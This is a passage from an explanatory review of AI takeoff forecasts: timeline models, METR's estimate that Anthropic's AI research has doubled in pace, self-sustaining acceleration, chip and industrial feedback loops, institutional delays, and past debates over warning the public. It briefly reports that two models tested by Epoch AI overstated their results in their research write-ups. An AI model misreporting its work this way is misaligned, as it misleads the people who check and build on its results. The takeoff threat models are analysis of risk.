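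Patel argues partly from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems by combining known ideas with enormous persistence, though it has shown little ability to ask profound new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and can test whether they do. The comparison is a good reason to expect rapid automation of research on well-defined problems, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly AI will then master fields where good results are hard to recognise.

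### Precise answers from guessed inputs

The most common objection to these models is that they turn guesses into precise probabilities. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a model posted on LessWrong by ronbodkin, shows how much one guess can matter. It separates two parts of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large one, which AI can practise because it can check the answer. The other is judging whether a better test score means a model is really better, which is much harder to check.

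In ronbodkin's main version, AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast as at the first, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If AI improves at both equally fast, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the date is June 2027. Nobody has measured this ratio well, and changing it moves the forecast by 20 months.

The modellers largely accept the objection. Davidson and Houlden warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Kokotajlo trusts the AI Futures Project's model less for takeoff than for the date of automated coding. But people who forecast without a model are also guessing, and nobody else can inspect their guesses, whereas both modelling teams put their models online so that readers can change the inputs. The AI Futures Project also thinks that extending measured trends has a better record than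 intuition alone.

This seems a good reason to build models but a weaker reason to trust their results. Knowing that Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about research taste is useful because researchers can try to measure it. Agreement between methods is less reassuring. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of dating the Automated Coder gave almost the same answer, though he had supplied the guesses for all three. Less than three months later, the group estimated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent.

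### Where each forecast starts and stops

The first five rows of the table concern how long part of the takeoff lasts or how much progress it contains. The rest are forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, measured from November 2026.

| Forecast | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can readily automate all of them | About 3 years |
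| Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | One year later | About 60% chance of over 3 years' progress, 20% of over 10 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Within 2027 |
| Lifland, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 |
| Kokotajlo's inputs, reported by the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
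| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About a 1 in 3 chance within a year |
| Patel, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

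## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research already, at least at Anthropic, whose models seem to have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to revise the dates in their forecasts. AI companies also publish figures on how their researchers use AI, and a few outside groups have tested how well AI does research alone. These sources measure different things, and the largest numbers are usually the least informative about the pace of progress.

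### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

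Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer or another model can grade. METR was far from certain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines the results of many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models get nearly everything right on the easier tests. METR found that AECI scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, summarised METR's findings as showing that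 the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR estimated that the past year had brought as much progress on these tests as the two years before it.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and people worried about a race might even welcome it.

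METR disclosed several other weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How firm is the figure of two?

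The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The published scores therefore can't establish a doubling without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

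When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the ratio of recent to earlier progress much larger. On METR's graph, AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. If Anthropic's normal pace was actually 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times.

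Progress may have sped up for good or jumped only once. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model far ahead of its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from an unusually large model, in which case progress could later slow again. It adds that Anthropic may optimise for its own tests, which would inflate its scores on them. It also discusses futurist and novelist Ramez Naam's attempt to convert the Mythos Preview score to the scale of Epoch AI's public index.

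*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is sceptical of AI that improves itself. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam believes that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Naam's essay appeared in September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment, when outsiders could see only the models that Anthropic had chosen to describe.

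Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that those models alone could fit a one-time jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, because they kept improving quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

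In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the points quite well. This is a forum user's exercise with few data points, but it shows how much of the 1.9 could come from one event. METR's findings fit Naam's doubts about an imminent explosion better than they fit the idea that nothing has changed.

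### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The staff it interviewed disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

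Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80 percent is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses to train its models, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI helps them prepare more experiments, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips to run them on. Tadepalli uses this equation:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

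Doubling the pace with no extra compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and compute also doubles the pace, but labour then accounts for only 55 percent of the gain, and some of the extra labour comes from new employees. When Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

AI was preparing the experiments, which gave Anthropic more use for the chips, so it's fair to credit AI for the compute too when explaining why the speed-up happened. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for thinking about takeoff, because a speed-up that also needs more chips will be harder to continue.

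In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, instead works out what the doubled pace implies about Anthropic's researchers. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute is still growing at its old rate, software progress must triple in speed for the overall pace to double. Cotra allows for a software speedup of two to three times.

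Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work to double or triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the required uplift at about 10, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in a day.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This agreement is weak evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure could be much too high or too low. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute, as Tadepalli supposes, a considerably smaller speedup from AI would explain the same progress.

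### Code, supervision and self-reports

AI companies' own figures have risen much more steeply than AECI scores. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Merged code is code added to the company's shared programs, so the count at least excludes code that people threw away.

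Eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding and the rest of the work count equally, and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI also takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, useful code has risen only fourfold and research output has doubled.

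Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the uplift from coding agents using several economic models, and every model gave a figure above 2. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is a striking change in how people work there, but AI's share of the progress may be smaller, since researchers presumably hand over the easiest tasks first. Some of the AI's work may also be work that nobody would have done otherwise. If all of it were, and people did as much as before, total work would have risen by only about a third.

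OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows how much the company values AI coding but doesn't measure what the coding achieved. A hundredfold rise is also easier from a tiny starting point.

Another problem with self-reported uplift is that people can feel much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both in a survey published in May. The median answers were that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People may spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. When METR asked the same question about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times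 in March 2027. The upward trend seems more trustworthy than the individual estimates, because METR itself gave reasons to doubt their size.

Surveys inside AI companies are no more reliable. Anthropic used one as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but thought the survey offered little support for it. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, their framing may have influenced the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

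Two months later, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make the AI as valuable to Anthropic as having employees who worked without it but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. It considers an uplift that large very unlikely.

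### The test for self-sustaining acceleration

A large uplift also isn't enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their test is how much more research a company gets done each time its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

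The condition has three parts:

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from more efficient software) > 1

The first part, r, is the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. For the third part, they looked at how index scores rise with training compute and assumed that better software has the same effect. A 1 percent improvement in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the score, so one point takes about a 15 percent improvement.

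When r is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as software efficiency to keep progress steady. One extra point requires about 15 percent more efficiency, so it must also raise the company's research effort by about 15 percent. If it raises research effort by more, progress speeds up by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

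Nobody has measured the gain from a single point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated an average. They started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not conclusively shown any benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as the staff estimated for Mythos Preview, each point multiplied productivity by an average of the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9 percent.

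Even the fourfold uplift falls well short of the more than ninefold uplift that gains of 15 percent a point would have produced. The 9 percent figure is also generous, because the authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and because human labour is only part of what goes into research.

The average could easily hide a recent change, though. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has in fact been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

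The threshold is also uncertain. The estimates they list for software efficiency growth range from 1.5x a year for pretraining small models to 10x a year for everything that goes into a model. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, given how quickly OpenAI has increased its use of AI for coding. The table applies their formula to some of these values.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
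|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

A fourfold uplift would pass the test if efficiency really improves tenfold each year while effort triples, but it would fall far short if effort grows tenfold. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for settling whether the test is passed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could release most of this without revealing how the advances work.

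An acceleration could also pass the test and still be limited. AI might keep getting better at AI research and other tasks with checkable answers, but improve much more slowly at other tasks. Or it might speed up only one part of model development, which would soon have little room left for improvement. For example, if the low-level programs that run a model's calculations are already 50 percent efficient, AI labour can at most double their efficiency.

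### What AI can do without researchers

Most of this evidence concerns AI working alongside people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do an important piece of research alone by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

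The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that hopes to run millions of AIs as researchers would need people or other AI systems to check their claims before anyone built on them.

Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

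These tests are small, covering one method and two questions, and the companies have better models internally. Still, the results fit METR's finding, quoted by Chan and Huamani, that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The tests are good evidence that Anthropic hasn't automated AI research, but rather poor evidence about whether AI has sped it up, because a model that can't finish a project alone can still save a researcher days of coding, and many such savings could speed up research overall.

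AI's judgement also seems to be improving. Favaro and Clark compared decisions that Claude made during AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life", early hints that significant autonomous contributions could come soon.

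Progress of this kind is becoming harder to track. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty with public models, and scores on many of Anthropic's internal tests are close to the maximum. Once a model gets almost everything right on a test, that test can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

### What a doubled pace means for takeoff

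If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate, progress that would have taken four years will take two. That would be a big change for anyone writing regulations, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising.

Cotra points out that AI would have to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. Hiring and extra compute used to be enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is twice as fast, ideas get harder to find about twice as fast, so research effort has to grow faster too. If the help from AI stopped increasing and nothing else made up for it, progress would slow towards its old rate. A year of sustained faster progress would therefore suggest that the feedback loop was already contributing, but not that it could run without more chips and people.

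Cotra also supposes that each improvement in AI keeps raising the uplift. On that naive extrapolation, superintelligence arrives within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details, and a doubled pace is a weak test of bottlenecks, since a shortage of compute might start to slow progress only once research labour was far more plentiful. Anthropic also kept getting more compute throughout, so its experience can't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

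The AECI could help distinguish between these possibilities if it remains usable. At the current pace, it would rise by about 29 points over the next year. A rise closer to 60 would be strong evidence that progress was compounding, while a return to 15 would suggest that the 2026 speedup was temporary. Neither result would show how quickly AI was improving at work that computers can't easily grade.

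Outsiders may learn late how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

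METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought Anthropic had already passed it.

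## Would the physical world change as quickly as the software?

The physical world would probably change more slowly than the software at first. A company can put a better AI model to work almost immediately, but doctors still have to test a new drug on patients, and builders still have to put up a new factory. AI could become far better than people at science while hospitals, factories and armies looked much as they do now.

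In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by physical technology, counting how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by 2028. On the fast view, AI then improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes, and soon afterwards produces centuries' worth of inventions. On the slow view, AI progress can't take off until robots also build the chips, so physical changes appear earlier, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could wipe out humanity expect no takeoff at all, only slightly faster research.

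### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of producing chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so more chips are made.

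The last column of the table uses effective compute, in which making software ten times as efficient counts the same as having ten times as many chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate alone | Possible growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 1 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | 1 million times |
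| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000 times |

These are very rough guesses. Each jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so software alone has room for about four more such jumps and the three loops together for about eight. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another three.

The slower feedback loops, in chip research and chip production, are more likely to accelerate. In the past, doubling all the resources for chip research led to roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even slight improvements in their design make each doubling faster than the last. Scarce raw materials could slow this, though people have usually found substitutes or better ways to mine.

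A takeoff could therefore happen even if the returns to software research, r, are below 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 percent for all three loops. They find three scenarios fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology aren't enough. AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots expand chip production, then slowly accelerates until it is extremely fast.
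- **Bumpy.** Software quickly becomes about a thousand times better and then slows down. The other loops take over later, and start slowly.
- **Rapid.** Software becomes at least a million times better within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before software runs out of room.

The 90 percent figure applies only if robots can already do every job in the supply chain and neither regulation nor war interferes, so it isn't an estimate of when such a takeoff would begin.

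The scenarios also differ in who would be in charge. One American company might control a software explosion, but an explosion that depended on chip production would need suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and probably the industrial capacity of countries such as China.

### How quickly could factories multiply?

A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to make millions of robots. Until then, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to direct human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Robots that build robots might then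 double in number about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates a similar rate from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as possible, output could double roughly every year, or in under two years with construction delays. Reinvesting only half would double output every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because it would lack the workers to staff the extra factories.

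Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it requires robots that can replace nearly all industrial workers. The economy would start with very few of these robots. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, with electricity generation alone taking about four.

Military power would change unevenly for the same reason. AI could write programs for cyberattacks as quickly as any other code, but drones and missiles have to be built in factories. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Still, the first country to build powerful AI might not win. According to Sarma and colleagues, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their economies, whoever had invented it.

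### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that can replace human researchers will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They apply the same kind of growth equation used for AI research to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. This β means that ideas get harder to find much faster than in the estimates for AI. Making progress ten times faster for a decade then requires a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort, or about one doubling a year.

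Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches humanity's, even though companies can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't accelerate its own development. That is a ten-millionfold increase in a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress according to the equation.

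The equation includes only thinking, but research also needs laboratories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could simulate some experiments, reuse old data and plan the remaining experiments far more carefully. They allow for the physical limits by requiring ten times as much AI effort, which still leaves a huge margin.

That margin depends on extra researchers staying useful. In a footnote, they try an equation based on a suggestion from Trammell, in which every tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear" on this model. Nobody has observed research with nearly that many researchers, so their conclusion seems possible but much less secure than the 300-year figure suggests.

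A century of progress would also be an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the average could reach a century with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few physical experiments advanced quickly enough.

### Where a vaccine loses time

The Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was one of the fastest ever developed. BioNTech designed candidates within weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. The main trial began in late July and reported results in November, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. It took until late 2021 for half the world's people to get a first dose of any Covid vaccine.

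An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few weeks out of almost two years. It might have saved more by helping to choose the best candidate or organise the trial sooner. But volunteers got their second dose three weeks after their first, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them had fallen ill to compare the vaccinated group with the others. A million AI researchers couldn't have shortened either wait much. Companies then had to manufacture billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them one at a time.

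Some of the delay in approval was a choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A government could change that rule, but it couldn't speed up the immune response.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects to take decades because institutions will slow them. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use the products. Electricity brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their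 buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

The need for safety slows adoption too. Some hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's tests, but in real use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason: developers couldn't put unreliable cars on the roads just to collect more data.

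In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent two years earlier, and that the internet had taken about five years to spread as far as AI had in two. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of all working hours. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only about 7 percent of firms used AI, and that construction and wholesale trade largely did not. These figures all describe the use of much less capable AI, so they are a weak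 guide to how employers would treat AI that could do a whole job.

The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. It also thinks superintelligence could help cut red tape. Sarma and colleagues describe a related view that highly capable AI could adapt itself to each organisation and learn on the job. Binder adds that a country that banned the robots would see its rivals grow rich with them, so regulation would probably delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of nine counterarguments, was less confident and left open how strong the regulatory response would be.

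The doctors show that people will use AI without official approval if it is easy to consult, but asking a chatbot about a treatment is very different from licensing a drug. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly convincing about hospitals and building sites. Their argument is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and they explicitly exclude military AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects of a software explosion but wouldn't prevent one.

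### What each speed leaves for safety work

If AI progress became ten times faster, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety test as it now does in two and a half years. It would make ten years' worth of progress during a one-year accident investigation, and thirty years' worth while a law took three years to pass. AI could help researchers design tests and look for flaws, but it couldn't shorten a study of how a model behaves over six months of real use.

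MacAskill and Moorhouse compare going through a century of change in ten years to living through the last hundred years while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but officials would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

People have often made technology safer by learning from accidents. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. This approach requires enough time between accidents to make new rules. If takeoff depended on chip factories that take years to build, governments could repeat this process several times. In a software explosion, the models might be several generations ahead by the time a new rule took effect.

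A lack of visible change in the physical world could also mislead governments. If Cotra's fast view is right, a government that waited for robot factories or a wave of new medicines before acting would miss the period when testing mattered most.

Chan and colleagues expect defences to keep pace best in mostly digital areas such as cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and repair. But somebody still has to install the repairs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. They also acknowledge that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

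Biological threats are harder to keep up with. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Attackers also need physical materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials now. They expect restrictions on releasing AI models to give defenders only a few extra months, because freely downloadable models are so close behind the best ones. That might be enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to build and staff a vaccine factory.

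## Why have researchers disagreed about warning the public?

Researchers disagree about warning the public mostly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much notice people would get. They also disagree about how public alarm affects a research field, so two people who are equally worried about AI can still differ on what to tell the public.

### A "Scary Idea" and a remark about Mars

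In 2010 the best-known source of warnings was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ben Goertzel had once been its director of research, and the institute had helped fund OpenCog, his project to build an AI with general intelligence. He explained why he disagreed with its warnings in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

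The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel said he couldn't find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself from things the institute's supporters often said:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds probably wouldn't care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose them.
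- Once AI is clever enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- If nobody has proved such an AI safe, it will probably end up not respecting people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously become as intelligent as a very clever person, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He therefore wanted researchers to build simple systems first, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, and study their behavior before deciding whether to go on. This plan makes sense only if takeoff leaves enough time for that study.

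Some of the institute's supporters told Goertzel they hoped his project would fail. One commenter said that going ahead without being certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that holding back AI that could cure diseases was more like killing his grandmother.

Many AI researchers thought the danger was too remote to discuss. When the philosopher Huw Price raised it in the *New York Times*, Dechter (2013) wrote in *Is AI scary?* of being "not remotely worried" and mentioned many months of toil on an AI algorithm. The most famous remark of this kind came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years,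 but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. Ng also named the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as critics of the hype about superintelligence. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* records his hope to "finally lay that argument to rest".

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter in 2016 by asking fellows of the main professional association for AI when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that, of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

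Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni's survey hadn't asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" while believing the risk was real. Bostrom had used a survey that did ask, and more than half of the leading researchers who answered it gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effects of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell were right, since a forecast of when a technology will arrive doesn't measure how dangerous it will be.

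### The letters of 2023

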